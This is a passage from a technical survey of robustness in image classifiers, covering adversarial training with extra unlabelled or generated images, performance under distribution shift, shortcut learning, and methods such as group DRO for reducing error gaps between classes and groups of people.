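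One weakness of a fixed test is that developers can adapt their defences to it. *RobustBench*, the paper that describes the ranking, invites outsiders to submit results from attacks tailored to a particular defence. Nobody can standardise such attacks, so the ranking accepts only certain types of network.

### Unlabelled photographs and generated images

Schmidt and colleagues had proved for a simple task that robustness can require far more training examples than ordinary accuracy. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proved for the same task that the additional examples need no labels. Robustness mainly requires the answer to stay the same when the input changes slightly, and developers can train for that without knowing the right answer.

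To test this on CIFAR-10, they took 500,000 unlabelled pictures from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. With robust self-training, in which an ordinary network supplies the missing labels, the final network reached a clean accuracy of 89.7% and a robust accuracy of 62.5%, or 59.5% under AutoAttack. When they used the same pictures without adversarial training, clean accuracy was 96.4% and robust accuracy was zero.

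Additional training images improved robustness almost as much without labels as with them. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, 531,000 additional unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and adding the true labels raised it by at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that labelled images gave.

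This is encouraging for a manufacturer whose cars record far more footage than annotators can label, provided the footage is relevant. In the theory of Carmon and colleagues, if only half of the unlabelled examples are relevant, developers need twice as many relevant examples as they would if all were relevant, and so four times as many unlabelled examples in total.

Generated images can replace the additional photographs. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained generative models on the CIFAR-10 training photographs alone and used them to produce new, similar images. A classifier trained with these images reached a robust accuracy of 66.1%. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer generator and reached 70.7%. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with the limit of 8/255,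 all under AutoAttack.

| Training | Images beyond the 50,000 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, 2018 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Adversarial, 2020 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
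| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The networks differ in size, so the table as a whole is not a controlled experiment. But the 2020, 2021 and 2023 networks share one design, so the gain of almost 14 points in robust accuracy between them must come from the images and the longer training. Clean accuracy also rose by 8 points. The two should not have improved together this much if the task itself forced developers to trade one for the other. Most of the accuracy that early adversarial training lost on CIFAR-10 was therefore recoverable.

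Surprisingly, generated images help even though a generator trained only on the 50,000 photographs cannot add new information about cats. They probably help by making it harder for the classifier to memorise individual photographs. Wang and colleagues found that generated images eliminated robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines as training continues. Gowal and colleagues found that even random images that look nothing like photographs can improve robustness.

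Generated images improve robustness more when the generator was trained on a broader set of images. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, a network trained without generated images had a robust accuracy of 21.6%. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.4%, while adding a million from a generator trained on the much larger ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. Clean accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6% and 65.2% respectively. If developers lack pictures of pedestrians in snow, a generator is unlikely to make up for this unless its training data included snow from other sources.

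### The estimated ceiling of 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula for the loss:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of images and $E$ the loss that remains when both are unlimited. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the generated images.

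According to the formula, the record network of 2023 was too large for the number of images it had learned from. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third as large, trained on more images, did better, at 71.6%. With more computation, the team reached 73.7%, the record at the time.

According to the formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The prediction extrapolates from training runs about a billion times smaller, so the exact ceiling is uncertain. But nobody will solve the problem in practice by scaling alone, whether the ceiling is 88% or 93%.

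To find out whether the remaining 10% is due to flaws in the networks, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the best network. The humans classified about 64% of them correctly. Assuming they would also have classified all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the alteration had made them ambiguous or recognisable as something else. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%.

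The sample was very small, with only three people, all of whom knew the research. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered images, so low resolution may account for a third of their errors. The invalid images still matter to the dispute about whether accuracy and robustness conflict. Yang and colleagues had argued that they need not, because photographs of different classes in CIFAR-10 differ by almost seven times the attack limit. Yet changes within the limit can apparently make people see a different animal, so the distance between photographs is a poor guide to how people would classify the images between them. Raghunathan and colleagues had relied on people recognising altered images easily, which they do not always do at this attack size.

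*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains when a classifier trained on images from diffusion models also learns to match those models' internal representations. The 2023 and 2024 experiments used the same type of generator.

### Differences between classes

The average hides large differences between classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with both ordinary and adversarial training, and compared the errors for each class. The training set has the same number of images in every class, so a shortage of images in some classes cannot explain the differences.

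| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

After ordinary training, an attack succeeded on every image. Adversarial training protected about two thirds of the car images but only a sixth of the cat images. It also tripled the errors on unaltered cat images.

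Xu and colleagues explain this with two normally distributed classes, one of which is more spread out and therefore harder to classify. Training against attacks has the same effect as moving both classes closer together by the size of the attack. The best threshold then shifts towards the harder class, so the clean error rises for that class and falls for the easier one. Tran and colleagues' numerical example in the section on fairness shows the same shift.

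Their remedy requires that no class have an error much above the average, and gives more weight in training to classes that break this rule. A function could partly satisfy the rule by getting worse at cars, which would again be levelling down. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) balances both the classes that altered images come from and the classes the network mistakes them for, and reports a significant improvement. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the results of earlier remedies as "not satisfying". Newer methods adjust the strength of the alterations for each class or train directly for the worst class.

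*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) evaluates networks after training. It scores each image by how much more confident the network is in the correct class than in the runner-up, then averages the scores by class. Cats had the lowest average in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 networks and dogs in the other four. The networks were trained by diverse methods, so the weakness probably comes from the images themselves, since cats and dogs look alike.

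The gap between the best and worst class was generally wider in more robust networks, which Shah and colleagues interpret as a tension between robustness and fairness. Their figures can also be read more favourably. The network with the highest RobustBench accuracy had a gap of 0.33 and scored 0.28 on cats, the worst class. The network with the lowest accuracy had a gap of only 0.13 but scored 0.04 on cats. The first network is therefore better on worst-group error despite its wider gap, and its inequality relative to the average score was also lower.

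Shah and colleagues describe the score as a certified lower bound on the alteration needed to change an answer. This seems too strong, because the score depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the network's confidence without changing its answers. At a low enough temperature, almost every ImageNet picture that the network classifies correctly would get the maximum score of about 1.25, even if a small alteration could change the answer. The score is better suited to finding weak classes than to guaranteeing their robustness.

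The results in this section concern image classes, such as "cat" and "car", which are different answers a network can give. Groups of people differ from classes in this respect, because a pedestrian detector should give the same answer for a child and an adult. The results therefore do not show that adversarial training harms any group of people. They matter for safety when some classes are more dangerous to miss, for example if a network recognises most road signs reliably but not stop signs.

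Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021) studied the opposite influence, that of fairness measures on robustness, in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*. They used eight datasets about matters such as mortgages, income and heart disease, with real groups defined by race, sex or age. Reweighting the training data to make decisions more equal tended to reduce resistance to attacks, sometimes markedly, but increased it in a few cases. Each robustness test used only 20 records, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

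### How far formal proofs reach

Attacks give an upper limit on a network's robustness, which formal verification can replace with a proof. A verifier calculates bounds on the network's output that hold for every allowed change to an image. If the bounds are too loose to be conclusive, it splits the problem into cases and calculates new bounds for each, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of splits.

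The National Academies base their account of the state of the art in neural network verification on an international competition whose benchmarks are small image sets such as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Precise methods struggle with medium-sized networks on the harder sets, and even some small networks are intractable. The committee says verification is "orders of magnitude behind" the networks used in practice to interpret camera images. It wrote this in 2025 using results up to 2023, so the limit may have moved.

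Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee without analysing the inside of the network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer leads by enough, a theorem guarantees that no alteration below a certain total size can change it. Carmon and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies for each image they certified, and adding unlabelled pictures to the training data raised the share of images with a guarantee by about 5 percentage points. Certifying every frame from a car's camera at 30 frames per second would take 300,000 runs of the network per second. The guarantee applies only to the most common answer, and it has a small chance of being wrong because it rests on a random sample.

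### Fog, dirt and worn sensors

A robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10 is little evidence of how well a network handles bad weather. The test covers the worst-case choice of tiny changes, whereas fog makes large changes that no opponent has chosen. If light fog replaces 20% of each pixel's value with a grey of value 200, a black pixel rises from 0 to 40, five times the attack limit of 8. A speck of dirt or a dead pixel can change a value by 200. A network could therefore do well against attacks and badly in fog, or vice versa.

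Some sensor wear falls within the limit. A camera that has lost 3% of its sensitivity lowers even the brightest value by less than 8 out of 255, so a proof of robustness at 8/255 would cover it. But testers can also darken the test images by 3% and measure the result, which takes far less computation than a proof and works for a network of any size. For weather, the National Academies suggest training a generative model to imitate the change and then verifying the detector against everything the model can produce. Such a proof would apply to real weather only to the extent that the model imitates it accurately.

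Whether adversarial training also helps under natural change depends on the data and the type of alteration. In their 2026 analysis of shortcuts, Wang and colleagues found a benefit only when the change to each feature was limited separately. When the total change was limited instead, they found no consistent benefit and often a loss. This result is a reason not to assume that adversarial training helps in fog, but because the data were synthetic, it cannot predict whether the training would help or harm performance with a real camera, or by how much.

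Adversarial training is worthwhile where someone could plausibly tamper with the input. Where the main threat is weather or wear, the money is probably better spent on images from those conditions. *RobustBench* evaluates networks on common corruptions, such as noise and blur, separately from attacks. For choosing a network to handle weather or wear, the corruption results are a more relevant starting point than the attack results, but they don't replace footage recorded in real conditions such as fog.

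## Experiments on training data and performance in changed conditions

A learned function can lose accuracy under changes far milder than fog. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid annotators the original instructions. The best ImageNet network classified 82.9% of the old images correctly but only 72.2% of the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the best network's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and older networks lost 8 percentage points or more.

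### Test sets rebuilt from the same source

Later networks gained more on the new test images than on the old ones. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If developers had spent years tuning their networks to the old images, as some suspected, later networks should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues could not exclude a loss that affects every network equally, but chance does not explain the lower accuracy on the new images, since 10,000 images give a margin of about one point.

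The way people select test images explains much more. An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who agree that it shows the object in its label. Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
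| At least 70% of annotators agreed | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The 14-point difference is about as large as the range across nearly all the convolutional networks tested, which span years of research.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in how the new images were matched to the old ones. About ten annotators judged each image, so its selection frequency was a noisy estimate, and some hard images scored well by luck. When 40 annotators judged each image, the average frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new, so the new images were harder to recognise. After correcting for this noise, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remain unexplained.

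After the correction, the networks appear to perform better and the test sets appear less reliable. If annotators discard every image they disagree about, a detector's measured miss rate falls even though the detector hasn't changed. Developers should therefore report how many images the annotators discarded and why.

### Accuracy before and after a shift

The orderly relation between old and new accuracy also appears outside rebuilt test sets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on data like its training data and on data from changed conditions. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other on suitably scaled axes, the results often lay close to a straight line. In the table, an R² of 1 would mean that a model's accuracy before the shift exactly determines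 its accuracy afterwards.

| Task | What changed | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | New cameras (pre-trained models) | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise in every pixel | 0.44 |

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line can arise. Two classes follow normal distributions. The shift multiplies the distance between their means by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves the means in a random direction. With many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to whatever direction a linear function uses, so this last change hardly matters. What remains is

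$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}})\ \approx\ \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}})$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts it into a distance from the decision threshold in standard deviations. With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, a function that is 95% accurate before the shift is 87.5% accurate afterwards, and one that is 99% accurate drops to 94.8%. Both lose accuracy, but the better one stays better.

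The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues in the section on statistics bounds how much accuracy can fall after a shift, but it cannot predict a regular loss like this one. Where the linear relationship holds, a manufacturer can compare versions of a detector in Spain and expect the same ranking in Norway, but it still needs Norwegian test data to find out how many pedestrians the best version misses there.

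### Functions that are equal in testing and differ in use

The line fits the results very poorly for Camelyon17, a set of images of breast-cancer tissue from several hospitals. The function has to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour. Miller and colleagues compared models that were 95% accurate on patches from the hospitals that supplied the training data. At a hospital that had supplied none, these models' accuracy ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to about 95%. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue.

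This is called underspecification because the training data and the usual test do not determine which of many functions the developers get. The functions agree on images with familiar stains but disagree on images with an unfamiliar one. The variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so chance differences in a single run do not fully explain it. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

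To tell the functions apart, testers need patches from at least one hospital that contributed no training data. A good result on those patches is only weak evidence of how a function will perform at a third hospital with yet another stain.

Models that are more accurate before a shift can be less accurate after it. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) show this on several real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, and argue that earlier studies could have missed it because they selected models in a biased way. When this happens, developers who keep only the model with the best ordinary test result discard the one that would have done best after the shift.

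Wrong labels in the training data are one possible cause of large errors in changed conditions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that, for linear functions, noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can produce a large error after a shift. Roughly, a function can only reproduce a wrong label by giving weight to features that have nothing to do with the right answer. This adds little error while those features stay as they were in training, but much more once they change.

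Some methods aim to detect such losses without labelling new images, for example from the function's confidence on those images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared these methods and found that they fail when the groups in the data differ by a strong shortcut, which is when developers most need a warning. When it instead divided a dataset by object category, without a strong shortcut, the predicted and actual rankings of models agreed fairly well, with average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

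### Effective robustness

If a new training method raises accuracy in changed conditions, it may only have produced a better function in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two effects. They fit a curve $\beta$ through the results of ordinary models, which gives the accuracy to expect after the shift from a model's accuracy before it. Effective robustness is the gain beyond that expectation:

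$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(A_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

Recht and colleagues' line predicts that a network scoring 75% on the original ImageNet test will score about 63% on the rebuilt one. A network with the same original score that gets 69% on the rebuilt test has an effective robustness of 6 points.

A method could lower both accuracies and still lift the model above the curve, so Taori and colleagues do not rely on a high $\rho$ alone. They also report how much the method changes accuracy after the shift, which they call relative robustness. The difference matters for adversarial training. In one video test, a network has to be right on the worst of about 20 neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained networks were steadier from frame to frame, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test. But among networks of one common design, their accuracy was 8.5 points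 lower than the ordinary version's.

Across 204 models, training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that gave effective robustness on several natural distribution shifts, and it did not do so reliably. A network trained on 11,000 object classes instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, but another trained on 300 million images lost 0.2 points.

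### What made CLIP robust

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, did much better. It learned from 400 million captioned images from the web, and classifies a picture by finding the description that fits it best. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, CLIP models lost about 6 points of accuracy, while most other models lost 12. CLIP differed from earlier models in so many ways that the cause of the improvement was unclear.

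In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested possible causes of CLIP's robustness one at a time. To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network on the images with captions and another on the same images with class labels. Both networks showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy in changed conditions, and both were far less robust than CLIP.

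They also ran an experiment on 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr, a dataset on which CLIP training does give effective robustness. They trained a network on the pictures alone, then taught it the ImageNet classes using only the captions that contained a class name, about a ninth of the total. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

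Changing the wording of the descriptions did not help, nor did training on ImageNet images with CLIP's type of loss function. Earlier experiments had shown that a larger random sample from the same source only moves a model along the line. That leaves the choice of images, and Fang and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the images is the cause. This is plausible but goes a little further than the experiments show, because Flickr pictures differ from ImageNet in many respects and nobody varied diversity alone.

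CLIP's 400 million training images might also have included near-copies of the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing every training image that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's own images do. Models trained on the rest lost little accuracy, so near-copies cannot be the main reason for CLIP's accuracy on the test sets.

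### Mixing sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources of 5 to 15 million captioned images each. No source was best on every test. Images from Shutterstock, a stock-photo agency, gave the best results on sketches, while images from the forum Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on household objects in unusual positions.

They then mixed 7.5 million pictures from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION, a collection from across the web. The mixture's effective robustness was lower than that of the better source alone and higher than that of the worse one. Changing the proportions moved it smoothly between the two, and using all 30 million pictures gave nearly the same line as using 15 million.

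This result describes the trend line rather than a model's position on it, so a larger mixture can still be more accurate in absolute terms, and a developer with too little data may accept some dilution. Nguyen and colleagues also found that averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave almost the same trend as training one model on an equal mixture of the two sources. Developers who already have a model for each source can therefore estimate the effect of merging the data before training a new model.

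Adding a source can do more direct harm when the sources differ in how common the hazard is. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays, with pneumonia in 5% of A's and 40% of B's, and each hospital's machine prints its own mark in the corner. In A's data alone, the mark does not help predict pneumonia, because every image has it. In the combined data, an image with B's mark is eight times as likely to show pneumonia as one with A's, so training favours a function that uses the mark. Using the mark also improves test results on new X-rays from A and B, but at a third hospital the mark is missing or means something else.

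The developers could remove the connection by keeping only 75 of hospital A's 950 healthy images, so that 40% of the images from each hospital show pneumonia, but this would discard seven eighths of hospital A's data. Giving more weight to A's 50 pneumonia images would keep all the data but has the same weakness as weighting a few night images.

### Why functions learn shortcuts

The printed mark is a shortcut, like the snow behind the bears. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists textures, backgrounds, rare words and clinical rules of thumb among the shortcuts that researchers have found. Shortcut use is easy to explain when the real feature is faint. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) explain why it also happens on easy tasks, where the real feature would be enough.

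They identify two causes. One is geometric: if a shortcut already fits most examples, the function can fit the data with smaller weights by using the shortcut for the majority and other features for the exceptions. The other is statistical and comes from the way training proceeds. A small calculation illustrates it. Let the real feature always equal the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and let the shortcut equal it in 95% of the examples. The function adds up the two features with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, both starting at zero, and training gradually reduces the average of $e^{-yf(x)}$. At first the shortcut's weight grows 90% as fast as the real feature's. It then levels off at

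$$w_2 \to \tfrac12\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 1.47$$

while $w_1$ keeps growing, but more and more slowly. When $w_1$ reaches 2, $w_2$ is about 1.2. The function already classifies every training example correctly, because the real feature outweighs the shortcut. If fog then halves the strength of the real feature, its contribution drops to 1, and every input with a misleading shortcut comes out wrong. Longer training helps, but denser fog soon requires far more of it. The function survives this fog once $w_1$ reaches about 2.7, which takes a little over twice as much training as reaching 2. If the fog left only a quarter of the real feature's strength, it would take about 65 times as much.

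More data from the same source would not change the 95%, so it would not change the calculation, but examples that break the connection would. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports a test on coloured handwritten digits, where colour usually matches the label in some sources and usually conflicts with it in another. Functions trained where colour and label matched did badly where the connection was reversed. Adding another source with the same connection left the worst result far below the typical one, while adding a source with the opposite connection brought the two close together.

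Developers can sometimes reduce a model's reliance on backgrounds without collecting new images, because most datasets already contain some exceptions to the usual pairing of object and background. In Waterbirds, a standard test, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A model trained in the ordinary way is only 57.3% accurate on the combination of bird and background that it classifies worst. Giving the exceptions more weight in training helps, but developers have to identify them first.

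*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) describes a way to find these exceptions using a function that has already been trained. The method applies the same disturbance to every training image and records which answers change. Answers change far more often for exceptions, because the function has fitted each one individually, whereas it classifies typical images by a shared rule that survives the disturbance. Rebalancing the training data with the images this method found raised the worst accuracy to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when people had labelled the backgrounds. The method looks useful for shortcuts that nobody thought of, but it can only find exceptions that are in the data. If no photograph shows a water bird on land, for example, one has to be added.

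### Simulated weather

For a car, the exceptions may be scenes that are dangerous or slow to film, so developers add artificial fog to existing images or render whole scenes by computer. Test results for simulated conditions need careful reading, because Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness on simulated disturbances, including fog and snow, was at most a weak predictor of effective robustness on natural shifts.

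This does not contradict the close fit for simulated fog in Miller and colleagues' results. More accurate networks tend to do better both in simulated fog and on new photographs, but the extra gain from a technique that targets the simulated disturbance often does not carry over to the natural test sets. Those sets contained new photographs and video frames, not footage filmed in bad weather, so they are indirect evidence about real fog.

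Miller and colleagues trained models to estimate the position of household objects from rendered images, then tested them on renderings with different lighting and textures. Accuracy before and after the change was closely related (R² = 0.975). But both sets were computer graphics, so the experiment did not test how well such models work on images from a real camera.

A manufacturer can test whether simulated fog is a good substitute for real fog in training its own detector. It trains one version on the existing footage, another with simulated fog added, and a third with real fog added, using the same number of images for each. It then compares their miss rates on real fog from a place that appears in none of the training sets. If the simulated images close most of the gap between the other two versions, they are a good substitute. If they only help in a test with simulated fog, the detector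 has learned features specific to the simulation.

### More data, more varied data or better-chosen data

Suppose a detector recognises 99% of pedestrians in southern Spain and 94.8% in a Norwegian winter, as on the line with a slope of 0.7. To reach 99% in Norway by moving along the line, it would have to recognise about 99.96% in Spain, cutting its misses there by a factor of 22. If misses halve each time the footage quadruples, that takes about 500 times as much Spanish footage. Filming in Norway is almost certainly cheaper. Collecting more of the same data is the right remedy when the detector still makes too many errors in the conditions it was trained for, or when the line shows that the shift lowers accuracy only slightly.

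Developers can find out which case applies by training on growing subsets, as Chen and colleagues did, and measuring each version in both places. If the Norwegian results improve too slowly as the footage grows, the developers need different images.

Training data needs to vary in the ways that matter for the new conditions. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet changed the linear relationship between accuracy in the original conditions and accuracy in changed ones for wildlife-camera images, but not for satellite images. They suspect that ImageNet's many camera angles help models recognise animals seen from a new angle, but don't help with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead. By the same reasoning, a detector that fails in snow needs training images of snow, and footage from ten more sunny cities might do little to improve it.

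Starting from a model pre-trained on broad data is nevertheless a sensible default. A Stanford team tested more than 500 models on images of animals, tissue and land use. The team used five measures of reliability, including accuracy on slightly different data and resistance to attacks. Almost every change to training improved only one measure. The main exception was pre-training, which raised the combined score by more than 10% but slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. This advantage can fade when developers adapt the model to their own data. Fang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that effective robustness falls almost steadily during this step.

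Special training methods are less effective than better data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods designed for unfamiliar conditions on seven datasets and found that careful ordinary training was as good as any of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still describes large gaps on natural shifts, even for methods that excel on artificial tasks.

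Better-chosen training data are the remedy when the function relies on a shortcut, or when it has learned something from one source that is false elsewhere. The warning signs are a large drop in performance at a new site, or large differences under changed conditions between models that performed equally well in testing.

Whichever data they add, developers have to test robustness and fairness again in the new conditions, as well as accuracy. Singh and colleagues trained models on records from one setting and tested them on records from another, for example urban and then rural households in Mexico. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15% for some models and datasets. Part of such a loss can come from a change in how common each answer is. In their data from a Portuguese bank, the share of customers who accepted an offer rose from 11% to 20%, which alone would lower the accuracy of a function that always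 answers "no" by more than 8 points. But resistance to attacks and equality between groups also fell considerably after the shift, so a function that treated groups alike in its developers' tests may not do so in use.

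## Experiments and audits on differences between groups of people

To find out whether an unbalanced training set causes unequal errors, researchers can change the balance and hold everything else fixed. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues did this with chest X-rays in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). They trained a network to detect 14 conditions, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. Each training set had 48,568 images, and the share of images from women varied between sets from 0% to 100%. Men's and women's images included the same number of cases of each condition, so neither the amount of data nor the frequency of disease could explain a difference in errors.

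The measure of performance was AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random image without it. Networks trained only on men did worse on women, and vice versa. When one sex supplied a quarter of the training images, the average result for that sex was still significantly lower than with an even split. But training only on one sex did not give significantly better results for that sex than an even split.

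The balanced set was therefore the best choice for both sexes, with no trade-off between them. In terms of Rolf and colleagues' formula, the network learned little from the last 24,000 images of women that it would not also have learned from images of men. Two other network designs and a second dataset gave the same pattern.

The original dataset was 43.5% female, which lies between the shares the experiment tested, so it is unclear whether an imbalance of that size does harm. The AUC for women can also hide a dangerous difference between the sexes, because it compares ill women only with healthy women. If a network lowered every woman's score by the same small amount, the AUC for women would not change, but a threshold shared by both sexes would miss more ill women.

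*Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* varies the frequency of disease instead, using photoacoustic images, which are made from the sound tissue emits when hit by a laser pulse. In the four training distributions, the disease was equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in men, or present only in men. When the disease is more common in men, a model can use sex as a shortcut for predicting it, like the printed mark on the X-rays from two hospitals. The test pool had only 40 images, so the measured differences are imprecise. If ten showed women with the disease, one more miss would raise the miss rate for women by ten percentage points.

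### Three ways to rebalance a training set

Developers often cannot collect a balanced dataset and have to correct the one they have. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is a common test of such corrections. The task is to classify whether a person is blond. In the training set, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a network can use being male as a shortcut for predicting "not blond". Each combination of hair colour and sex counts as a group, and the smallest, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

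The simplest correction is subsampling, in which developers discard images at random until every group is as small as the smallest, and then train as usual. On CelebA, this leaves 5,548 images, or about 3% of the data. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws from each group equally often during training, so a particular photograph of a blond man comes up about 52 times as often as one of a non-blond woman.

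Both methods correct for a group's size, although a small group can be easy and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) responds to the errors themselves. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an algorithm for it:

1. Give every group the same weight $q_g$.
2. Draw some training examples and calculate the loss $L_g$ for each group among them.
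3. Increase the weight of groups with a high loss and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss, counting each example in proportion to its group's weight, and return to step 2.

The number $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. The procedure approximates worst-group minimisation, and the network does not need group labels after training.

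Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and there is no high-loss group to weight more heavily. On CelebA, ordinary training and group DRO both produced networks that correctly classified practically every training image but only 41.1% of the worst group in the test set. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before the networks could memorise the images, accuracy on the worst group was 88.3% with group DRO and 25.0% with ordinary training.

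Small groups also have a larger generalisation gap. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on water and land backgrounds, the training set has only 56 images of water birds on land. A network trained with group DRO and a strong penalty on large parameters was 15.4 percentage points less accurate on test images of this group than on training images. For the largest group, the difference was 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a constant that the developers choose. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

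### Worst-group and average accuracy

MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs. The network has to decide, for example, whether the second sentence contradicts the first, and it can use words like "never" as a shortcut for predicting "contradiction". Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method and obtained the following accuracies.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
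| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

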